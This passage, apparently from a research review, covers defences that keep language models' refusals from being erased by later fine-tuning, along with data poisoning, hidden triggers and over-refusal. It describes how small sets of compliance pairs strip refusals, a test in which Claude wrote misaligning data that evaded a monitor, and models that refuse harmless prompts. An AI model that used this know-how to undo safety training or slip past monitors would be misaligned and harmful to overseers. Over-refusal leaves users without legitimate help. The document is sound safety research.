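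The selected pairs did about as well as the whole collection. For BeaverTails, the average harmful score was 61.6 with the selection and 62.1 with all the pairs, and for the other collection it was 25.9 with either. The selected pairs beat random pairs by about 3.5 points in both cases. The main gain is time, since alignment on the BeaverTails selection took 1.3 hours instead of 3.0. However, learning the scores took 3.9 hours, so a developer saves time only by reusing the selection. When combined with other defences, the selection raised the harmful score by about 2 points with Booster and with Vaccine, compared with using all the pairs, and lowered it by 3 points with T-Vaccine.

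The 200 refusal pairs used in step 3 came from the cleaner collection, so the BeaverTails scores may partly measure resemblance to well-written refusals.

### More training for the refusals that fail first

A developer who doesn't know what data a model will later be fine-tuned on can look for refusals that tend to fail whatever the data are. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models on three tasks, using film reviews, mathematics problems and news articles, with compliance pairs mixed into the data. They repeatedly tested the models during training on the prompts from the refusal pairs. Many of the same refusals failed in all three tasks, and the loss on these pairs was more sensitive to changes in the weights than the loss on the others. Far more refusals held than failed, so the ones that held dominated the average loss that ordinary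 alignment minimises.

The method first sorts the refusal pairs into two groups. The program fine-tunes an aligned model on Alpaca with 10% compliance pairs and checks its answers at intervals. A pair counts as vulnerable if its prompt ever receives a harmful answer that it did not receive at the start. The compliance pairs have no other use in this defence. A second alignment run then uses this loss for each group i:

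fᵢ(w) = (1 − λ) ℓᵢ(w) + λ ℓᵢ(w + εᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the alignment loss on the group, and εᵢ is a shift of fixed length in the direction that raises this loss fastest. The program gradually increases λ from 0 to 1, so training begins as ordinary refusal training and ends as sharpness-aware training. The goal is to minimise the larger of the two group losses. Each update has four steps:

1. The program picks a group at random, group i with probability qᵢ, and draws a batch of refusal pairs from it. Both probabilities start at one half.
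2. It finds the shift εᵢ and computes fᵢ.
3. It multiplies qᵢ by exp(c fᵢ / qᵢ), where c is a constant, and rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It updates the weights using the gradient of fᵢ.

Suppose both probabilities are 0.5, c is 0.5, and the losses are 0.4 for the vulnerable group and 0.1 for the other. Drawing the vulnerable group raises its probability to about 0.60, while drawing the other group raises that group's probability only to about 0.52. Over many updates, the program therefore trains more often on whichever group is doing worse. Dividing by qᵢ compensates for how rarely the program draws a group with a low probability.

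Chen and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 refusal pairs and trained all its weights in both stages. With 10% compliance pairs in the later data, the average harmful score over four tasks was 24.8, compared with 34.5 for plain refusal training, 31.3 for Vaccine and 34.8 for Booster. The grouping found with Llama-2 also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harmful score on the film reviews from 33.1 to 22.1.

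Much of this advantage does not depend on harmful data. After fine-tuning on film reviews alone, the method scored 12.4 and plain training 23.1, a gap of almost 11 points. With 20% compliance pairs, the gap was 13.5 points. Chen and colleagues scored the models only after later fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method made refusals last longer or taught them better in the first place. The method's score rose from 14.6 after one pass through the later data to 20.0 after five.

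On the film reviews with 10% compliance pairs, plain training scored 32.9, the method without groups 26.4 and the full method 20.0. The grouping therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and most of the rest probably comes from the shift in the weights. Training only on the vulnerable group scored 29.3 and a fixed rule favouring the smaller group scored 28.6, both worse than using no groups, so emphasising the weak refusals was not enough by itself.

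### Why ordinary refusals act on the first few words

The answers in the refusal pairs matter as well as the prompts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the study with ten compliance pairs, argues that alignment mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned in pretraining how a text with such an opening usually continues.

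Alignment training can therefore lower its loss by making a refusing opening likely and changing little else. The probability of a harmful answer with tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on is

p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where x is the prompt. As an invented example, suppose training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The harmful answer now has a probability of only 0.0008. But if anything makes the model produce h₁, it will complete the answer 80% of the time.

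The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for raters to penalise.

Later fine-tuning on compliance pairs then has little to undo. Unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients, so the training mostly changes the opening of the answer and has much less effect on the continuation, which is already likely. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 compliance pairs, the loss and the gradients were largest on the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six.

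Harmless data can produce the same pattern. The chat model tends to open a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many task datasets have no such opening. This mismatch also produces large gradients on the first tokens. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates disturb the openings of refusals as a side effect. Ten updates on dialogue summaries raised the share of harmful answers to 22.1%, and the remaining 600-plus updates raised it only to 25.5%.

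### Refusals that start after a harmful opening

To make refusals reach deeper into the answer, Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful prompt x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal r. The text breaks off partway through the harmful answer and switches abruptly to "I cannot fulfill your request." The loss for one example is

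−log p(r | x, h₁ … h_k)

The program computes the loss only on the refusal's tokens, so the harmful opening serves as context and the model is not trained to write it. Half of the time, the opening's length in tokens, k, is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal pair. Otherwise the program picks k at random from 1 to 100.

They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 such examples and, to preserve its other behaviour, on ordinary Alpaca instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers. The new model did return to refusing. When its answer started with 40 harmful tokens, it continued with harmful content 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original. Its win rate against an older model on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

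Its refusals also survived later fine-tuning better. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 rated as most harmful:

| Later training data | Original chat model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 compliance pairs | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Little of the damage remained with harmless data, but the model still gave harmful answers more than half the time with compliance pairs. Deeper refusals do not necessarily slow training on compliance pairs by much, because each harmful token that alignment makes unlikely produces its own large gradient.

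Part of the gain may come from extra refusal training, because half of the recovery examples were ordinary refusal pairs and the original model received no such extra training. For harmless data, raising the learning rate gradually is a much simpler remedy. When Qi and colleagues did this over the first ten updates, the original model's figure fell from 23.4% to 3.8% on the summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% on the database queries. A provider could do this without changing the alignment stage. The gradual increase made no difference with compliance pairs, where the original model still reached 89.4%, so the recovery examples help there for some other reason.

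Recovery examples teach a model to move from a harmful opening to a refusal. They do not directly address the opposite failure, in which a model opens with a refusal and then produces harmful content. Tian and colleagues observed this failure in damaged models.

### Refusals during pretraining

The selection methods and the recovery examples all use refusal pairs, and they all apply them after pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, put refusals into the pretraining data, mixed with other safety text. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights from scratch and prepared several kinds of data:

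- Rephrased text keeps the facts in moderately harmful web pages but adds context and explains the risks.
- Refusal dialogues turn the most harmful pages into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and gives a reason. These are the refusal pairs.
- Moral education texts turn those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- Tags are special markers that the program inserts at random places in harmful passages.

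All the models then went through instruction tuning that included refusals, after which they gave almost no harmful answers. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and measured how often they fulfilled harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
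| Safest text and rephrased text | 33.6% |
| The same with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same with refusal dialogues and moral education | 20.0% |

The models were almost equally safe before the mathematics training, so the differences afterward reflect how well their refusals lasted. This makes the test a cleaner measure of durability than the comparisons for Vaccine or vulnerability-aware alignment. The refusal dialogues reduced harmful compliance by 8.5 points, though the effect of each addition may depend on the order in which the researchers added the data. Adding the tags and using them to steer the model's answers brought harmful compliance to about 8%. The test used small models, one harmless dataset and no compliance pairs.

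### The best moment depends on how the model picks its words

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), much the same team, kept these kinds of data and varied when training on them started. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text at first. They added the safety data, including the refusal dialogues, at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

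The best starting point depended on the decoding method, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. With ordinary top-k decoding, which draws each token at random from the k most probable ones (here ten), models that started receiving the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were usually the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at 20% gave the best results.

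The alternative, SafeBeam, relies on the tags. It keeps several partial answers at once and computes how likely each is to continue with the marker for harmful text. It drops the half most likely to do so and extends the most fluent of the others. With SafeBeam, models trained on the safety data from the beginning were the safest, including after the mathematics training. An early start gives a model more time to associate the marker with harmful text. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text best in the models that started early.

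Jailbreaks optimised for each model were an exception. Against these, starting at 20% or 60% worked better than starting at the beginning, even with SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, timing made no noticeable difference.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a general grasp of language before safety training can work properly, but they did not test this explanation. Models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety data. The researchers reasonably reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, but this does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, because too much safety data could itself do harm. The error bars reflect repeated sampling of answers, so they do not show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs. The study gives developers a good reason to test timing together with the decoding method they plan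 to use, but not to settle on 20%.

### Toxic text that makes later correction easier

Using only the safest web text made refusals less durable in Safety Pretraining. Sam and colleagues' models that never received the safety data were the least safe before instruction tuning. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the pretraining data, without refusal pairs. They pretrained models with about a billion weights on a cleaned web collection and varied the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, from 0% to 25% of the data.

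Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its hidden states, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length one. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with others, suppressing it also damages them. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, giving a rare feature more training data reduced its entanglement. In the language models, adding 4chan text slightly improved the accuracy of probes for toxicity.

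The model with 10% toxic text was worse before any correction. On a test called Toxigen, where a classifier rates the toxicity of the model's text from 0 to 100, it scored 49.5, against 41.4 for the clean model. After direct preference optimisation, the order was reversed:

| Correction | Clean pretraining | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
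| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of hidden states | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes. With weak, medium or strong steering, the model's output was least toxic when toxic text made up 10% of the data, and more toxic when the share was higher.

Li and colleagues measured how well the correction worked but not whether it survived further training. A better-separated concept of toxicity might help a model learn refusals, but models largely keep their ability to recognize harmful requests after later fine-tuning anyway.

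### Does later training pull a model back to its pretraining?

A theory called elasticity gives a more general reason to put refusals into pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues argue that an aligned model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour when trained further. They treat a language model as a compressor, since text that it predicts well takes fewer bits to store. In their analysis, further training changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset, and the change is inversely proportional to the dataset's size.

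Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 600 billion tokens and aligns it on 5,000 refusals of 100 tokens each. The pretraining data are then 1.2 million times larger than the alignment data, so the theory predicts that further training will disturb the refusals far more than the pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues report that the effects of alignment fade quickly at first and more slowly once the model is close to its pretrained behaviour. They also find that the tendency to revert is stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

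However, a fast loss of refusals is not strong evidence for this explanation. In the two-outcome model, compliance pairs undo refusals quickly because the harmful loss is steep, and pretraining plays no part. Later fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test because it does not directly teach the model to comply, but the evidence from it is mixed. The damage that Cao and colleagues measured depended heavily on the dataset, and an explanation based on a general pull towards pretraining would have to account for that.

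*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no return to pretraining behaviour under benign training. It added documents about how AI systems behave to the pretraining data and studied whether the resulting models acted as their developers intended. The result is evidence against a universal pull towards pretraining. It does not show that refusals taught after pretraining would survive benign training, because the added documents were not refusal pairs and the outcome studied was not refusal of harmful requests.

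A direct test of timing would give two models the same refusal pairs in equal numbers, one during pretraining and the other afterwards. Maini and colleagues made the closest comparison here, using their tags. After the mathematics training, a model that had seen tagged text since pretraining fulfilled about 8% of harmful requests, while one that had seen it only in instruction tuning fulfilled about 30%. That favours an early start, but the first model had also seen far more tagged text.

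## How the same training could settle the model on harmful responses

Booster and Antibody are both designed to shrink the gradient that a compliance pair produces. In the two-outcome model, this gradient has length (1 − p) × s, where p is the probability of complying and s is the sensitivity. The developer wants s to fall, but the gradient also shrinks as p approaches one.

The loss on harmful responses can therefore be flat because the model cannot easily learn to comply, or because it already complies. A penalty on steepness alone is low in both cases.

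Sharpness-aware refusal training avoids this ambiguity because it seeks a flat region of the same loss it minimises. Huang and colleagues note that Booster's penalty resembles earlier penalties on gradient length that researchers used to improve generalisation. But Booster applies its penalty to the harmful loss, which the developer does not want to minimise. Like any smooth loss, the harmful loss is flat at its minimum, where the model gives harmful answers.

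### Antibody's reply

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the harmful loss "in isolation would encourage harmful outputs". They argue that Antibody avoids this by also minimising the alignment loss, which "forces the model to maintain a high harmful loss".

The alignment loss pushes towards refusal, but the penalty can push towards compliance. The reply holds only if the alignment loss outweighs the penalty or the model can lower the penalty without complying.

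### A threshold in the two-outcome model

The following illustrative calculation appears in neither paper. It adds Booster's penalty to the two-outcome model and keeps the sensitivity s fixed for now.

Suppose the simulated harmful step raises z by a small amount α. The harmful loss then falls by about α(1 − p), so the total loss is

−log(1 − p) + λα(1 − p)

The first term is the alignment loss, which has slope p in z. The second is the penalty. Since p rises with z at a rate of p(1 − p), the penalty has slope −λα p(1 − p). The total slope is therefore

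p [1 − λα(1 − p)]

Training moves z against the slope. If λα is below 1, the slope is positive for every p, so training always moves towards refusal. If λα is above 1, the slope is negative when p is small, and training makes a refusing model more compliant. It settles at

p = 1 − 1/(λα)

This is 0.5 for λα = 2 and 0.9 for λα = 10. The total loss shows the same shift:

| Probability of complying, p | Total loss, λα = 0.5 | Total loss, λα = 2 | Total loss, λα = 10 |
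|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 1.98 | 9.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.69 | 5.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 4.63 | 4.71 |

With λα = 10, a model that complies 90% of the time has about a third of the total loss of a model that refuses 98% of the time.

A model that refuses firmly drifts towards compliance slowly at first, because the slope is proportional to p. With λα = 2, p takes about 22 times as long to reach 0.1 when it starts at 0.001 as when it starts at 0.02. A developer might therefore teach refusals first and add the penalty later, whereas Booster applies it from the first update. But the Adam optimiser rescales small gradients, so the delay could be much shorter in practice.

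The approximation fails for long steps. The exact slope is p − λ(p′ − p), where p′ is the probability of complying after the simulated step. If the step is long enough to bring p′ close to one, the harmful gradient at the trial point vanishes and no longer cancels the harmful gradient at the starting point. Training then settles at p = λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.83 for λ = 5. Ordinary training on five compliance pairs for every refusal pair would settle at the same probability.

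### When the sensitivity can change

A real network can also lower the penalty by making z less sensitive to the weights, which is the intended solution. A step of length α in the weights raises z by αs, so the threshold applies to λαs. In the earlier Booster example, λ was 5 and the step raised z by 1, so training would settle at p = 0.74 by the exact formula. For the model with one tenth of the sensitivity, the step raises z by 0.1 and training leads to refusal.

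If training can change both p and s, the total loss approaches its lowest possible value, zero, as the model comes to always refuse and becomes completely insensitive. This intended solution is the best one, but training may not reach it. The total loss has slope λα(1 − p) in s, so training pushes a model at p = 0.9 towards lower sensitivity only about a tenth as strongly as it pushes a refusing model.

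The order of events also matters, because lower sensitivity slows every later change in z, including a return to refusal. In the units used earlier, refusal training takes about 3.1 units to bring p from 0.9 down to 0.5, but about 310 at one tenth of the sensitivity. A model that became compliant and then insensitive would therefore be much harder to correct than one that had only become compliant.

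Antibody's adaptive weight makes the outcome worse when s is fixed. Its rule requires every update to reduce the sharpness of the harmful loss by a set amount. If only z can change, the weight works out as

λₜ = ξ + 1 / (ρ(1 − p))

and the total slope as −ξρ p(1 − p). The contribution of the alignment loss has cancelled out. The slope is negative for every p between zero and one, so training moves towards compliance whatever the value of ξ.

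This happens because complying is then the only way to reduce the sharpness. If training can also adjust s, the weight for a firmly refusing model stays close to ξ, and there is again a threshold like Booster's. So Nguyen and colleagues' reply depends on the network having another way to flatten the harmful loss. Their measurements suggest it has one. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems without compliance pairs, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 0.95 with Antibody, 1.38 with Booster and 2.05 with plain refusal training.

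### What happened when Booster's penalty was too strong

Huang and colleagues varied λ and α separately, then fine-tuned each model on film reviews with 10% compliance pairs. The table sorts their results by the product λα:

| λ | α | λα | Harmful score after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 26.0 |
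| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 72.4 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 78.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 75.3 |

The first two rows are plain refusal training, which scored 33.7 in the main experiment, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores above 70 are meaningful, because those models ended up far less safe than models with no added defence. A customer would not have noticed, since accuracy on the film reviews stayed between 89% and 94%.

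The results fit the threshold only roughly. Every score for λα up to 2 is below the 33.7 of the main experiment, and four of the five scores for λα above 2 are very high. But λ = 50 with α = 0.1 did much less damage than λ = 5 with α = 0.5, when it should have done more if only the product mattered. At the low end, a product of 0.05 protected the model but a product of 0.1 did not. The two-outcome model may go wrong here because it assumes a constant sensitivity and a short simulated step.

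The exact formula suggests why a long step could be especially harmful. If the harmful gradients at the two ends of the step no longer resemble each other, the update contains an uncancelled push towards compliance with five times the weight of the alignment loss. That would also fit the similar scores for α = 0.5, 1 and 5. However, undefended models reached 75.3 after longer fine-tuning on the same mixture, so any model that has lost its refusals may score in the seventies.

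Choosing a safe setting is harder for a provider than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues say the best λ and α differ between customers' tasks, but the provider has to choose them before it knows those tasks.

### A low alignment loss without a high harmful loss

Huang and colleagues also tracked both losses during the alignment stage of Llama-2-7B, using the default settings:

| | Before the alignment stage | After plain refusal training | After Booster |
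|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss | 1.284 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Harmful loss | 1.582 | 3.920 | 1.736 |

Booster taught the refusals almost as well as plain training, but barely raised the harmful loss. If these losses are averages over tokens, the typical probability of a token in a harmful answer fell from about 0.21 to 0.18 with Booster and to 0.02 with plain training. The alignment loss evidently does not force the harmful loss to be high, at least in Booster.

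Huang and colleagues call the low starting value a "strange phenomenon". They conjecture that smoothing the harmful loss changes how much learning to refuse carries over to the harmful answers. The two-outcome model cannot represent this result, because in that model a low alignment loss always comes with a high harmful loss.

One possible explanation is that the refusal is shallow, meaning that training changes only the first few tokens. Suppose a harmful answer has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.582. If training lowers the first token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the rest unchanged, the model almost always refuses, but the average loss rises only to about 1.64.

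Booster may have trained the model to refuse while leaving the later tokens of a harmful answer likely. Its penalty favors this because likely tokens produce small gradients. This would be a milder version of the worry that training settles the model on harmful responses. Starting the model's answers with a few harmful tokens, as Qi and colleagues did in their study of shallow refusals, would test for it.

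The small gradients that Nguyen and colleagues measured after Antibody's alignment stage are hard to interpret for the same reason. The model refused reliably, but many later tokens of the harmful answers could still have been likely, which would also make the gradients small. Measuring the gradients separately for the opening and the rest of the answer would show how much lower sensitivity contributes to the small gradients.

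### Poor optimisation or a push towards compliance

Huang and colleagues explain the failure at large λ differently, suggesting that the model cannot optimise the safety loss well when the penalty has too much weight. For large α, they suggest that training becomes unstable or that the long step no longer simulates real harmful fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* likewise describes a larger λ as giving less relative weight to fitting the safety data, but this follows from the formula and is not independent evidence. In that paper's experiments, λ had a weak and inconsistent effect on refusals, and the ten test prompts were very unlikely to reveal a threshold.

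Poor optimisation and a push towards compliance can look the same after later fine-tuning, and both leave the alignment loss high. A third possibility is that the model learned to refuse but lost its refusals unusually quickly. Measurements at the end of the alignment stage could distinguish the three:

| What went wrong | Harmful score before later fine-tuning | Alignment loss | Harmful loss |
|---|---|---|---|
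| The model never learned to refuse | High | Near its starting value of 1.28 | Near its starting value of 1.58 |
| The penalty pushed the model towards compliance | High | High | Clearly below 1.58 |
| The model learned to refuse, but the refusals were fragile | Low | Low | No clear prediction |

The harmful loss is the most informative column, but Huang and colleagues report its starting value only for the default settings. At those settings the loss ended slightly above 1.58, so there is no sign that the penalty made harmful answers more likely than they were before the alignment stage. The same measurement at λ = 100 and α = 0.5 would show whether a stronger penalty made them more likely.

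The developer could also do a control run with an equally strong penalty computed on harmless text. If that penalty also prevented the model from learning to refuse, poor optimisation would be the more likely explanation.

### Harmful answers before later fine-tuning

The available direct measurements do not suggest that Booster settles the model on harmful responses at its usual settings. Huang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B before later fine-tuning and found a harmful score of 0.7 with Booster, compared with 1.5 with plain refusal training. Vaccine scored 0.6 and RepNoise 0.9.

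In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to each of four chat models. Before attacking the defended models, they measured how harmful each one was by its average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 held-out harmful prompts. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.013 with Vaccine, and Zephyr-7B-beta scored 0.028 with CTRAP. Five of the six defended Zephyr models, including the one with Booster, were less harmful than the undefended one.

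The sixth used an unlearning method that trains the model away from harmful answers while shifting its weights in the worst direction. Like the undefended Zephyr, it was more harmful at this point than the other five. This is probably because the method made little change to a model that was already harmful, since nothing in its loss rewards compliance.

These results cannot show how often a badly chosen penalty leads to compliance, because the way Zloczower and colleagues selected models tends to screen out those that have settled on harmful answers. For four of the defences, they chose settings using a validation score that combined harmfulness and general ability. For Booster and CTRAP, they used the last checkpoint saved before a validation check stopped training. A developer can also screen for compliance by testing the model on new harmful prompts before release, but this test would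 miss harmful continuations that are still likely if the model gets past its opening refusal.

TAR left its model more harmful at the start than the ordinary chat model. But a penalty on steepness does not explain this result, because TAR's loss for refusals does not include one.

### Which designs are exposed

Defences that train only on refusal pairs, such as Vaccine and sharpness-aware refusal training, do not have the compliant solution. In the two-outcome model, the slope of the alignment loss under a disturbance is p′, the probability of complying while the disturbance acts. That probability is always positive, so training always moves towards refusal. These methods can still fail to teach refusals, as Vaccine did in its original tests. Vulnerability-aware alignment also belongs in this group, since it uses compliance pairs only to find the refusals that fail first and then trains on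 refusal pairs alone.

Methods that use compliance pairs through a difference of harmful gradients, such as Booster, the flatness term in Antibody, and the combination of Vaccine and Booster, could settle the model on harmful responses. In the combination, Vaccine's disturbance raises the slope of the alignment loss from p to p′. This strengthens the push towards refusal, so the penalty would need more weight to overcome it. Antibody's third term also helps, because it trains the model to refuse after the simulated harmful step. But with its coefficient of 0.05, it raises the threshold weight only from 1 to about 1.05 for a short step.

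Designs that directly raise the harmful loss push the model away from compliance. Zloczower and colleagues include a term that does this in their general formula for methods like RepNoise. They also describe SEAM, a 2026 defence that raises the harmful loss while training the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks to oppose each other. In the two-outcome model, a term −βh, where h is the harmful loss and β is its weight, adds β(1 − p) to the slope, so training moves the model towards refusal.

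These designs are risky because the push never fades. It is strongest when p is close to zero, and it can drive a real model into meaningless answers, as it did when an early version of Booster collapsed. Refusal pairs and ordinary conversations in the training data teach the model to give sensible answers instead, but their losses still have to outweigh a term that can grow without limit.

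## Wrong labels, excess refusals and other mistakes that would also become durable

A training method that never rewards compliance can still make the wrong behaviour durable, because it protects whatever answers the developer put in the data. The alignment loss measures how well the model predicts the answer in each pair, whether or not that answer is right. If someone has filed a harmful answer among the refusal pairs, or paired a harmless question with a refusal, the loss on that pair is low when the model repeats the mistake. Sharpness-aware training looks for the shift in the weights that would make the mistaken answer least likely, then trains the model to give that answer despite the shift. Vaccine does the same with a disturbance to the activations.

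In the two-outcome model, cutting the sensitivity to a tenth makes a refusal last about a hundred times as long, and the same holds for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.98, reducing that to 0.5 takes about 490 units of training instead of 4.9. The developer wants this durability for proper refusals, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct.

Scattered mistakes matter less than consistent ones. If the model cannot tell 100 harmful prompts apart and five of them have compliant answers, it minimises its average loss by giving compliance a 5% probability. It will then refuse all 100 if it always picks the likelier answer. But if the wrong answers all concern one recognisable kind of request, the model can learn to comply with that kind.

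Booster depends on correct labels in two places. Its alignment loss has the weakness just described, and its penalty shrinks the gradient on the pairs the developer has labeled harmful. If the developer mislabels a harmless question and its useful answer as harmful, the penalty makes that answer harder to learn later.

### Bad answers that pass screening

Bad answers in alignment data are a practical problem. In the tests of Pharmacist, for example, the BeaverTails pairs barely taught a model to refuse. Flatness can also help unwanted behaviour last. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) found in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* that flatness-seeking training, combined with other techniques, made hidden unwanted behaviour in image classifiers survive later training on clean data.

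The obvious safeguard is to screen the data first. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stress test of such screening at Anthropic. The researchers had Claude write examples meant to misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor like those Anthropic runs in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences Anthropic uses. Still, a developer can't assume that screened data contain nothing worth removing later.

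Testing a suspicious batch of data by itself may not reveal the problem either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that training examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden behaviour once clean examples are added. In one experiment, a Qwen3-8B model trained only on the tainted examples never answered in German. When clean examples of the same kind were added, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained a particular cue, and never without the cue. In another experiment, the rate of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model, and hardly changed under an ordinary prompt.

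Clarke and colleagues suggest a statistical explanation. If the cue and the task always occur together, the model can learn to associate the behaviour with either. Adding clean examples of the same task without the cue makes the cue the better predictor of the behaviour. Their language-model experiments used two small models and almost always LoRA, so the effect may differ in larger models. The result is relevant to refusal training because developers routinely mix refusal pairs with ordinary conversations.

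Neither of these late-2026 studies tests a flat-region method. The claim that such a method would make the hidden behaviour harder to remove is therefore an inference from the loss formula and the work on image classifiers.

### Harmless words that become reasons to refuse

Correctly labelled refusal pairs can also teach a model to refuse harmless prompts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models on 20,000 prompts, four fifths of them harmless. They then tested the models on 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. Refusals rose from 6.0% to 59.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.4% to 36.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 17.2% to 62.4% for Qwen3-8B. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found a smaller effect. After refusal training, two models blocked more than 90% of attacks but refused over 20% of the harmless prompts that seemed toxic.

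Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace these errors to "refusal triggers", which are harmless cues in the harmful prompts. One of their example prompts asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The deception is the reason to refuse, but training also pairs the refusal with the harmless parts of the prompt, such as "Can you help me" and the request to create a video.

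To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the log-odds of refusing are a + b, where a counts only if the prompt contains a certain harmless phrase and b only if it has a harmful purpose. Both start at zero. If every refusal pair contains both features, each training step raises a and b equally, so when the total reaches 6, each is 3. A harmless prompt with the phrase then has log-odds of 3, and the model refuses it 95% of the time. Training on harmless prompts that contain the phrase and get a helpful answer lowers a, and training on the refusal pairs then raises b to compensate. Harmless examples without the phrase don't change a.

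Clarke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hidden behaviours. In their experiments, contrasting examples tied an unwanted behaviour to a cue. The result is better here because the examples tie refusal to the harmful purpose.

To test whether the triggers cause refusals, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep the rest. A version of Llama-3-8B previously trained not to refuse turned down 3.6% of these rewritten prompts. After training on refusal pairs alone, it turned down all of them. When the training also included harmless Alpaca examples, with four fifths of the weight in the loss, it still turned down 71.4%, but only 45.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details.

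Their remedy is to use the rewritten prompts, with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, again for the uncensored Llama model:

| Test | Before refusal training | Refusal pairs and Alpaca | Refusal pairs and matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% |
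| Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench (hard set) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmful prompts not refused, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful prompts not refused, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples almost eliminated refusals of mathematics problems and database queries with about a ninetieth of the data. The model still refused more than half of the prompts that resemble harmful ones. The paper describes refusal rates as falling below their starting level, but in this experiment they all stayed above it. The model also refused fewer harmful prompts than it did with Alpaca. All these figures come from searching for refusal phrases. Earlier work found that this method overstates harm, so some of the non-refusals may have been harmless.

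The problem also occurs when models are trained to refuse beyond the first few words of a response. Xue and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after a short compliant opening, much as in the safety recovery examples. Refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 4.9% to 99.9% when Alpaca was the harmless data, and to 55.3% when matched examples were used instead.

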